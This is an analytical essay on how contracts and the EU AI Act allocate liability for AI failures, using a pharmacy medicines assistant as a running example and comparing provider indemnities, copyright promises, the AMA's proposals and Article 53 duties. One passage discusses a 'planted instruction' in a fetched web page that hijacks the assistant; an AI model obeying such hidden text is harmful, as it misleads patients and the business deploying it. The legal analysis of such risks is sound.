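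Usage policies can help prevent harm. The provider can't see whether a pharmacist is checking the answers, but the threat of uncapped liability gives the pharmacy a reason to keep the pharmacist. The policies are less effective when the breach is unrelated to the injury. OpenAI's indemnity covers claims "related to" use in breach of the agreement, so OpenAI could argue that a missing healthcare addendum triggers the indemnity even if a faulty model caused the overdose.

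### A €1,000,000 claim under a €60,000 cap

Suppose the pharmacy chain pays its provider €60,000 a year. The customer with liver damage needs a transplant, and her claim comes to €1,000,000. The provider was wholly to blame, but she sues the pharmacy and wins.

The pharmacy pays her the full amount and seeks to recover it from the provider. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, it recovers at most €60,000, or 6%, and bears the other €940,000. Even €60,000 is optimistic, because the pharmacy first needs a legal ground for its claim, and the disclaimer has removed the obvious one, a promise that the answers would be accurate. The provider would then argue that compensation paid to an outsider is an indirect loss, and if that succeeds, the pharmacy recovers nothing.

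The outcome differs if she sues the provider instead. The table shows how the same €1,000,000 could be split under terms like these, excluding legal costs.

| Whom she sues | What happens next | Pharmacy bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | It recovers up to the cap | €940,000 | €60,000 |
| Pharmacy | Its payment counts as an excluded indirect loss | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Provider | The pharmacy's indemnity applies | €1,000,000 | €0 |
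| Provider | No indemnity applies | €60,000 at most | €940,000 at least |

The last row shows why the indemnity matters so much to a provider. The cap also limits the pharmacy's liability, so without an indemnity the provider could recover little, even if the pharmacy had caused the whole accident.

A cap based on fees also has little to do with how much damage the product can cause. A pharmacy that has been a customer for only two months has paid €10,000, so that is its cap. If the same fault injures a second patient, OpenAI's total liability stays at one year's fees, and the pharmacy recovers 3% of its losses rather than 6%. If the pharmacy switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, its cap falls even though the risk is higher.

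A liability cap greatly weakens the provider's incentive to test. In the earlier example, testing cost €22,000 and cut the chance of a €1,000,000 loss by four percentage points, which reduced the expected loss by €40,000. A provider whose liability is capped at €60,000 saves only 4% of €60,000, or €2,400, so it won't test for the sake of one such customer.

The provider would test if it had ten such customers, because one round of testing protects them all. Big providers have far more than ten business customers, so a cap leaves them some reason to test, but they count only 6% of the benefit. Across a thousand pharmacies, the same improvement would prevent €40 million in expected harm and save the provider €2.4 million. A provider that considered only its liability would not spend €3 million on it.

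### The three failures under these terms

In failure B, where the pharmacy connected old leaflets and dropped the pharmacist's check, the terms rightly put the loss on the pharmacy, which was the least-cost avoider. The leaflets are customer-supplied data, so the claim falls within the customer indemnity in Anthropic's terms as well as OpenAI's.

The terms give customers little protection against failure A, in which a new model version gives wrong dose limits. OpenAI promises that its service will match the documentation, but this helps only if the documentation covered something like the accuracy of medical answers. It also promises notice of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide to leave, and must give thirty days' written notice. However, a version that answers every question fluently but gets the doses wrong may not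 count as a material reduction. Anthropic's main terms contain no comparable promise about updates.

If the patient sues OpenAI over failure A, the indemnity as worded would make the pharmacy pay for OpenAI's mistake. American courts often refuse to apply an indemnity to the protected company's own negligence unless the wording clearly covers it, so the pharmacy would have a decent argument against paying. The result is less certain under Anthropic's terms. The patient's claim is in some sense related to her question, which is a user input, but the clause may only be meant for claims about the input itself, such as a stolen document that someone pasted in. Few public rulings are likely to settle these points, because both contracts send disputes between provider and customer to private arbitration.

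The outcome of failure C, the planted instruction, depends on the definition of inputs. Anthropic defines them as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. The pharmacy's software fetched the web page and sent it to the model, so the attacker's hidden text arguably became the pharmacy's own input. The pharmacy therefore has a strong reason to restrict the assistant to trusted sites. Poor public scores may still reduce the provider's sales, but it has almost no contractual reason to make the model better at resisting such attacks.

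### Why providers want these terms, and why customers object

The main argument for the terms is that the customer knows what it is using the model for. A provider sells the same access to a pharmacy and to an agency that writes shampoo slogans. If it were fully liable to both, it would have to charge for the risk. In the example, a careful provider and a careful pharmacy still leave a 1% chance of a €1,000,000 loss. If that is the chance per year, the expected annual loss is €10,000, a sixth of the pharmacy's fee. Without the pharmacist's check, the chance is 4% and the expected loss is €40,000.

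A model provider can't tell which of its pharmacy customers have a pharmacist checking the model's answers. Without a liability cap, it would probably raise the price for everyone, and an agency that uses the model to write shampoo ads would end up paying for the pharmacies' accidents. With a cap, the price stays low and each pharmacy, which knows its own risk, can buy insurance or take more care.

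This is a good argument for making the pharmacy pay for its own leaflets, but a much weaker one for capping the provider's liability for a bad new version, because that fault doesn't depend on how careful the customer is. Even a pharmacy that was notified of the change and tested the new version with a few hundred questions could miss many flaws.

Defenders of the terms can also reply that customers who dislike them are free to negotiate, and Anthropic's terms do allow changes that both sides sign. But even buyers with lawyers can struggle to get better terms. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that AI vendors may resist giving broad indemnities. Anthropic's terms also provide that neither side counts as the drafter. This weakens the rule that courts read an unclear clause against whoever wrote it, which traditionally protects the weaker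 party. The AI LEAD Act would ban some contract terms that shift liability.

Others expect the market to fix the problem. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece on a website for doctors, predicts that successful clinical AI vendors will offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification". The piece argues that disclaiming everything was tolerable when software only booked appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It also advises investors to ask founders how they divide liability with the clinician.

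Model providers show little sign of this. The indemnity that OpenAI's customers must give it has widened, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records new disclaimers for OpenAI's financial services products in September 2026. The companies KevinMD refers to mostly sell finished clinical software, and many of them presumably buy their models on terms like those in the table. A vendor that gives a hospital a generous indemnity without getting a similar one from its model provider carries the provider's risk as well as its own.

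These contracts can also burden the patient, who hasn't signed them. According to Medical Brief, Harvard Law School professor Glenn Cohen says the companies may blame each other and may have agreements that reallocate liability between them. The patient may have to wait through a second dispute, between the defendants, over who pays her claim.

### The American Medical Association's framework

Doctors have made the most organised objection so far. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

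Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, explains that the AMA thinks physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from faulty tools, because much of the development and deployment of clinical AI is outside their control. Indemnities would be an understandable target. Even if legislators carefully divided responsibility among developers, health systems and physicians, a clinic that had signed an uncapped indemnity might still have to pay the developer's share.

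An older AMA policy comes very close to Calabresi's test. It called for placing liability on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and avert the harm, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should be liable for system failures and misdiagnoses, and anyone who requires others to use an AI system should bear all the associated liability.

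In November 2026 the AMA followed the framework with a call for state and federal laws. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants protection for physicians who used a tool as intended, and liability for hospitals, insurers and technology vendors when a product whose use was mandatory causes harm. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

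The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would reduce what doctors pay. A doctor is often the last person who could notice a wrong dose, and has less reason to check if she can't be sued. Protecting only doctors who used the tool as intended limits this problem, provided that the intended use includes checking the answer. But a vendor can then defeat the protection by writing a demanding review duty into its terms, which leaves the doctor liable again.

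Such wording mattered in a wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. Bettelheim reports that the tool's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement helped to establish whose decision had gone wrong. A model provider whose terms make the customer responsible for reviewing every output would probably want to make the same argument.

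It is less persuasive when the reviewer cannot practically spot the error. In an AMA example cited by Bettelheim, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. The AMA's disclosure proposal might help more in such cases than a ban on indemnities. If the pharmacy in failure A had seen that a new version scored worse on dosage questions, it could have switched the assistant off before anyone took the tablets.

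## Copyright indemnities and what they leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic generally promise to protect their business customers against copyright claims. If a publisher sues a pharmacy because its AI assistant copied passages from a medicines handbook, the provider will usually run the defence and pay the damages, without the usual cap on liability. Neither company makes a similar promise if one of the pharmacy's customers sues over liver damage blamed on the assistant.

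### From the publisher's demand to the payment

Suppose the assistant reproduces several paragraphs of the handbook when answering a question about painkillers, and the publisher sues the pharmacy for €300,000. The pharmacy first has to check whether the provider's indemnity covers the claim. Anthropic covers third-party claims that a customer's paid use of its services, or an output from that use, violates an intellectual property right. It would not cover a complaint that the paragraphs gave the wrong dose.

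The pharmacy then has to notify the provider promptly and cooperate with it. Under Anthropic's terms, late notice releases Anthropic from its promise only if the delay materially harms the defence.

From then on, the provider picks the lawyers, decides the strategy and negotiates any settlement. Anthropic's customers can reject a settlement that makes them admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing duty, and OpenAI lets customers join the defence with their own lawyers at their own expense. The provider's interests differ somewhat from the pharmacy's. The provider might spend €500,000 fighting a €300,000 claim because a defeat would encourage publishers to sue its other customers, while the pharmacy may just want the dispute to end.

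Finally, the provider pays. If the publisher settles for €120,000, OpenAI pays all of it, whereas under a cap of €60,000 the pharmacy would have paid half. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement exempts its promise about outputs from any cap, and OpenAI can't materially reduce that promise without the customer's written consent. Anthropic's promise is also uncapped, but Anthropic can change it for the future on thirty days' notice. Read literally, Anthropic's promise covers a court judgment, or an arbitrator's award under a settlement that Anthropic approved, but not an ordinary settlement with no arbitrator. But Anthropic would have negotiated that settlement itself, so it would struggle to argue that the customer should pay.

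The indemnity does not cover the pharmacy's own losses. If OpenAI expects an infringement claim, it can buy a licence or change the service. If neither is practicable, it can end the contract and refund unused prepayments, but the refund would not include the cost of rebuilding a website designed around the assistant.

### Training claims and output claims

An author can bring a training claim, alleging that the provider copied protected works to build the model, or an output claim, alleging that a particular answer reproduces a protected work. Suggs and Venables (2023), in *Shared fate*, announced a separate promise from Google for each. They wrote that the training data promise was "actually not a new protection", because Google already offered an intellectual property indemnity with all its services and customers had only asked for confirmation. The promise about outputs added further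 protection.

Anthropic's indemnity clause expressly mentions training data. OpenAI's older business terms did too, but its May 2025 agreement covers only claims that "the Services" infringe. That wording may well include claims about training data, since the model is part of the service, but the customer would have to argue that it does.

Authors have mostly brought training claims against the companies that did the training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books Anthropic had used for training. According to Kochetkov's *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies in a central library was not.

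Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors and publishers gave up only claims about past conduct and kept the right to sue over outputs. American courts can normally award $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss, though the highest awards require wilful infringement. A trial could therefore have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion.

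Anthropic paid this money as the defendant, not under an indemnity. A pharmacy that sends questions to Anthropic's model hasn't downloaded a pirated book, and it is hard to see what a publisher would sue it for. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, a newsletter article from 2023, when the promises were new, says it is unclear how a user becomes liable for protected material that was in the training data but never appeared in an output. So the promise about training data probably costs providers very little. It would matter more if a court held that merely using or distributing a model infringes the copyright in the works it was trained on.

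Providers' indemnities don't cover claims over data that the customer had no right to use, so a customer that does its own training can be exposed. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, another 2025 case that Kochetkov describes, Ross had used a competitor's legal material to build its own research tool. The court rejected its fair use defence because the use was commercial and not transformative, and because a market for licensing training data existed. A business that fine-tunes a model on a competitor's database runs much the same risk.

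### What the promises cover now

In September 2023, Microsoft became the first of the four big providers discussed here to promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, starting with customers of its Copilot assistants. Google followed in October, and OpenAI in November with a promise it called Copyright Shield. Anthropic made a similar promise near the end of the year, after Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM had done so, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

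Some providers announced indemnities before adding them to their contracts. Michael Cherry, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), asked whether customers could enforce a commitment in a blog post before Microsoft put it into their agreements. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content* noted that OpenAI hadn't yet fully updated its terms either.

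Providers now put their copyright indemnities in contract terms, so customers no longer have to rely on blog posts. The table compares the promises about outputs in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's commercial terms, and Google's clause as reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. That copy predates 29 May 2026, when Google Cloud (2026) replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" and updated the definition.

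| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Paid use of services under the commercial terms | Paid use of listed services, with Google's own models or customised versions of them |
| Safeguards | No cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant citation, filtering or safety features | None listed, beyond following the contract | No cover if the customer disregarded or disabled citations, filters or instructions |
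| Modified output | No cover | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes | No cover |
| Combination with other material | No cover if used with products or services from outside OpenAI | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the combination | Not listed in the output clause |
| Known infringement | No cover if the customer or its users knew or should have known | No cover if the customer knew or should have known | No cover if the customer knew or should have known, or kept using the output after a complaint |
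| Customer's own data | No cover if the customer or its users had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's data | No cover if the customer had no right to the data used to customise the model |
| Trademarks | No cover for use in trade | No cover for use in trade | No cover for use in trade |

Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from practising a patented invention contained in an output, as when a factory adopts a patented process that the model described. OpenAI excludes synthetic voices made with its Prompt-to-Voice feature and everything it offers as a beta. Google's terms for Workspace, its office software, provide no indemnity for pre-release features and limit Google's liability for them to $25,000 or the usual cap, whichever is lower (Google, 2026).

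Coverage also depends on which model the customer uses. The April 2026 list of covered products from Google Cloud (2026) names five model families for its developer platform, all Google's own, and covers only generally available versions.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets the most detailed conditions for indemnity. It applies to customers who build applications on Azure OpenAI Service or similar configurable products. They must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright, test the application for copied material, address any significant copying they find and keep a report. For open-ended text generation, they must also turn on one filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. If a publisher sues, the customer must prove that it met these requirements before Microsoft will provide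 a defense.

Some applications respond faster by displaying an answer before the filter has finished checking it. Microsoft doesn't cover text that the filter then flags as protected. Users of ready-made Copilots can't change the safety systems and don't have to meet these conditions. Microsoft also excludes trademark claims, such as one over a generated logo that happens to resemble an existing one, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*.

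### Whether the provider is the cheaper avoider

The economic case for these indemnities starts with the provider's control over the training data. A pharmacy can't inspect that data or remove pirated books from it. But the promise about training data adds almost nothing to the provider's incentive to be careful, because authors can already sue the provider directly. The prospect of paying $1.5 billion is a much stronger incentive than an indemnity that customers have little cause to use.

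The promise about outputs adds more, because it gives the provider a reason to reduce the risk of copying. Suppose a thousand pharmacies each face a 0.1% chance per year of a €300,000 copyright claim. Each pharmacy expects to lose €300 a year, so a filter that halves the risk would save it €150 a year, too little for any pharmacy to build one. A provider that has promised to pay all the claims expects to lose €300,000 a year. The same filter would save it €150,000 a year, so it would be willing to spend €100,000 on it. The provider also knows what the model was trained on, which makes copied passages easier to recognise.

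A copyright filter only works if the customer leaves it on, so the provider and the customer both have to take care. The indemnities handle this roughly as Shavell described for drivers and pedestrians, making the provider pay regardless of fault unless the customer was careless. A pharmacy will bear the loss if it turns off the filter to make its assistant faster or keeps showing a passage after the publisher complains.

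Some exclusions weaken these indemnities because they apply even to careful customers. OpenAI doesn't cover an output that the customer combines with products or services from outside OpenAI. Businesses buy API access to use outputs in their own products, so this exclusion, read literally, could remove most of the protection. An arbitrator would probably read it more narrowly, since OpenAI can't have meant to promise API customers nothing. Anthropic's version is better because it applies only to the extent that the combination gave rise to the claim. If a pharmacy's chatbot reproduces a copyrighted handbook from the model's training, the exclusion doesn't apply just because the pharmacy's logo appears next to the answer. It does apply if the pharmacy loaded an unlicensed copy of the handbook into its database, and the pharmacy rightly pays.

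OpenAI's exclusion for known infringement also applies when the customer's users knew about the infringement. The pharmacy could therefore lose its protection if a shopper deliberately gets the assistant to recite a copyrighted book. The pharmacy can limit this risk by restricting the topics the assistant will discuss, but OpenAI is probably better placed to detect such attempts.

### A sales tool, and for whom

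Providers use these promises as selling points. Suggs and Venables told customers that if they faced a copyright challenge, "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved". They called the two promises together an "industry-first approach", although customers already had the one about training data. Synthedia thought the aim was to make adoption easier, because pending lawsuits against model providers might lead companies' lawyers to delay it.

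An indemnity offered as a sales tool can still improve incentives. An uncapped indemnity costs more for a provider whose model often copies protected work, so a provider that expects many claims should be less willing to offer one. The offer is therefore some evidence that the model copies less, but exclusions weaken that evidence because customers can't easily tell a generous indemnity from one that will rarely apply.

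Google's indemnity reached small customers automatically because Google put it in its public terms. Bigger customers do better in other ways. OpenAI's indemnity for ChatGPT outputs covers the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans but doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams. The testing Microsoft requires costs about the same whether a customer spends €6,000 a year or €6 million. If a test costs €10,000, the small customer may sensibly skip it and go without protection.

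These indemnities also favour big providers, because even an uncapped indemnity is worth only what the provider can pay. A start-up could copy Anthropic's clause word for word and still be unable to pay a large judgment. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers often has no indemnity from any provider.

### Why the promise stops at intellectual property

By December 2026, none of the four providers had extended its standard indemnity to cover false statements, physical injury or discrimination. If the assistant wrongly tells a shopper that a local doctor has lost her licence, the pharmacy defends the doctor's lawsuit at its own expense. It may also have to defend the provider, under the indemnity that the customer gives the provider.

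OpenAI's newest terms, in force since November 2026 at the latest, explicitly make customers responsible for what its dots do on their behalf. Dots are personal AI agents that can send messages and make purchases. Customers must set limits, review what the agents do and promptly report payment errors to their bank. If a pharmacy's dot orders 10,000 boxes of tablets instead of 1,000, the pharmacy pays, even if its instructions were clear.

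Moral hazard is one possible explanation. A person who doesn't bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, so a pharmacy with full protection against injury claims might lay off the pharmacist who checks the answers. In the earlier two-party example, a deployer with an unconditional indemnity would save nothing by paying €14,000 for a human check.

Copyright indemnities already limit moral hazard by making protection conditional on care. Suppose the provider covers injury claims only if a pharmacist approved the model's answer. This works like the negligence rule in the earlier example, with the roles reversed: the pharmacy pays for the check to keep its protection, and the provider tests its model because it bears the remaining loss. The provider would have to charge more to cover that loss, but that isn't a reason to refuse the indemnity. Compliance would be harder to prove than whether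 a filter was on, though a signed log of approvals would help a lot. Moral hazard therefore explains why an injury indemnity would need conditions much better than it explains why providers don't offer one.

Another explanation is that injury losses are correlated, so many can occur together. If a new model version gives wrong doses in a thousand pharmacies and each faces one €1,000,000 claim, the provider owes €1 billion for a single mistake. This danger is one reason insurers are wary of AI. Yet copyright losses can also be correlated. One library of pirated books led to claims over about 480,000 works, and providers still offer uncapped copyright indemnities. They may accept this risk because claims against customers mostly concern individual outputs and are therefore less likely to arrive all at once. Without figures on what providers have paid under these indemnities, it is hard to tell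 how much correlation matters to them.

The texts offer better evidence that providers avoid losses that depend on how the customer uses an output. Comparing a paragraph with a handbook can show whether it was copied, but whether a dose is dangerous depends on who takes it and what else they take. The intellectual property exclusions fit this pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all decline to cover trademark claims that arise when a business trades under a generated logo, and Anthropic also declines to cover patent claims that arise when a factory carries out a patented process described in an output. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which puts the pharmacy's use well outside what it is willing to accept liability for.

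That explains a refusal to cover failure B, where the pharmacy connected old leaflets, but it is a poor reason to refuse to cover failure A, where the customer used the model as before and the provider's update caused the harm. A provider could promise to pay for injuries that a new version causes on questions the old version answered correctly, and keep its exclusions for everything else. Proving that the old version answered correctly would require access to it, which the provider controls.

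Custom probably also helps explain why providers cover copyright claims but not some other harms, and Google has said so. It already gave an ordinary intellectual property indemnity with all its services, and it extended that indemnity to generated outputs when customers' lawyers worried about copyright. From January 2027, Colorado law will also void some indemnities for discrimination, so part of the gap in coverage there will be required by law rather than chosen by providers. For injuries, the history of Google's indemnity suggests that providers might offer more protection if enough large customers refused to sign without it.

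## Duties along the chain under the EU AI Act

Under their standard contracts, providers owe a pharmacy little information about a new model version and usually no compensation for injuries it causes. The EU AI Act partly makes up for the lack of information by requiring companies along the chain to test, document and supervise AI. Authorities can fine companies that don't comply, but the Act doesn't require anyone to compensate injured patients.

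The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reprinted in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American provider that sells API access to a Spanish pharmacy must therefore comply.

### What a model provider owes its customers

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to businesses that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary mainly help authors and publishers.

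The provider's duty to inform customers matters most to the pharmacy. The information must give the pharmacy "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and the provider must keep it up to date. But an annex lists the minimum contents, and these are mostly technical: the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, its usage policy, the formats it accepts, its licence and the origin of its training data. The list omits the results of the provider's own evaluations, which must be in the file for the authorities.

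A provider could therefore supply every item on the list without telling the pharmacy how often the model gets a dose wrong. The pharmacy could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without that figure. This is a decent argument if the provider has the figure, but a provider that never tested dosage questions has no figure to share, and Article 53 doesn't require it to run that test.

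Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

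These extra duties may do little about a wrong dose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact and be able to spread at scale along the chain. A version that gives wrong doses in a thousand pharmacies might well meet the last two conditions, but much weaker models also get doses wrong, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. Incident reporting is more promising, because the Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident. But the report goes to the AI Office, not to the other pharmacies using the same version.

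### What the Code of Practice adds

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply with them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form. Signatories also agree to answer customers' requests for further necessary information within fourteen days, barring exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. A pharmacy could ask how a new version handles dosage questions and expect an answer within two weeks, but the provider may reply that it hasn't checked. The copyright chapter commits signatories to using technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected works.

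The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They must test the model as customers might use it, for example with tools attached, and bring in independent evaluators. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

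Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to demonstrate compliance. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, states in its preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives a provider that presumption, meaning that the authorities must treat it as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Signing the Code therefore helps a provider show the AI Office that it complies, but does not make it immune from action by the Office or from a patient's lawsuit.

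### High-risk systems and the agreements behind them

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as employment and education. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product safety laws.

The company that builds a high-risk AI system, usually the integrator, must manage its risks, use suitable data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the input data it controls is relevant, and keep logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous,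 the deployer must suspend its use and report the problem.

A medicines assistant isn't in any of the eight areas, but it could be high-risk as a medical device. Software that just finds the right leaflet probably isn't a device, but software that tells an individual patient what dose to take may well be one, and most such software needs an outside assessment. Whether the assistant is high-risk therefore depends largely on what the pharmacy says it is for.

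A disclaimer alone may not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products that can serve many purposes, would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the other materials showed that they were feasible and foreseeable.

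Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explicitly added AI models to this requirement and introduced fines for breaches. Suppliers of free open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt.

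The agreement must cover what the integrator needs to comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to allocate liability for accidents, so it can still cap the provider's liability at twelve months' fees.

Under Article 25, a business that changes another company's finished AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in a usage policy may therefore remove the duty to disclose known failures to a customer that needs to know about them. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, so it is more useful to a pharmacy that buys access to a model.

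### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms the new dates in the table.

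| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, customer information, copyright policy and training summary | Model provider | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | Provider of such a model | Same dates |
| Commission's power to enforce these duties and impose fines | Model provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Making clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026 |
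| High-risk duties in the listed areas, including supplier agreements and deployers' duties | Integrator, supplier and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Integrator, supplier and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

At present, the Act places far more duties on the model provider than on the pharmacy. The pharmacy must make clear that its assistant is an AI and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The staff duty was stronger before the Omnibus, when companies had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The current arrangement is nearly the reverse of the one Laufer and colleagues warned about, in which a weak minimum standard binds only the specialist.

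A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. This grace period also covers further units of the same type. A pharmacy that launches its assistant in 2027 might therefore avoid the medical device deadline for years. It is unclear whether switching to a new model version would count as a significant change. If it did, the provider could end the pharmacy's grace period with a routine update.

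The two companies also answer to different authorities. The Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, through the AI Office. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power over many AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, made the underlying model. The pharmacy's assistant runs on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it. An investigation into one overdose could therefore involve two authorities, one able to inspect the assistant and the other the model.

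### Fines without compensation

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can impose fines of the same size for breaches of most high-risk duties, although smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. The patient can complain to an authority, but she needs a separate legal claim to get compensation.

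The Commission had planned to connect the Act's duties to civil liability. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), if a company had broken a requirement of the Act meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts would have presumed causation unless the company proved otherwise. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

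The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Teichmann, a lawyer writing in the journal SCRIPTed, still treats the directive as pending and relies on it to "close the accountability loop" between the Act's duties and compensation. Without the directive, much of that connection is missing.

A breach of the Act can still help a claimant. Under the new product liability directive, courts must presume that a product is defective after some breaches of safety rules. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may treat the Act's duties as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In Germany, a person who breaks a statute meant to protect others is also liable for the resulting harm, but the courts would have to decide which of the Act's duties qualify. Consumer associations can bring collective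 actions over breaches of the Act, but a claim for money needs a basis in other law.

Proving causation under national law is much easier in some cases than in others. If the pharmacy broke a duty to have a competent person oversee the assistant, the patient can call a pharmacist to testify that anyone qualified would have spotted the wrong dose. If the provider failed to update its documentation, the patient has to show that the pharmacy would have read the new version, understood the danger and switched the assistant off. The abandoned presumption would have helped most with claims like the one against the provider, the company most able to pay damages.

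### Whether the information reaches the deployer

The Act's documentation duties only prevent harm if useful information arrives in time. The most detailed evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored the main models of 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then contest the results.

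The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several indicators stricter, and the group of companies changed.

The 13 companies averaged 75% on safeguards for downstream use, such as built-in protections and guidance for customers, but only 32% on risks. Just four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. All 13 published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions, so their customers may struggle to tell which version they are using. A pharmacy would need this information to catch failure A.

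Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than about risks because good test results attract customers, while reports of risks could lead to lawsuits. If so, liability can discourage providers from disclosing information that would help deployers take care. A legal duty to disclose should help, since a provider that has to reveal a weakness anyway gains less by keeping quiet.

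The index measures public disclosure, not compliance with Article 53, and a provider may send its documentation to customers privately. The researchers also selected the models in May 2025, before the duties applied. A large bank may well receive much more than the provider publishes, whereas a small pharmacy that signs up online probably depends on what is public.

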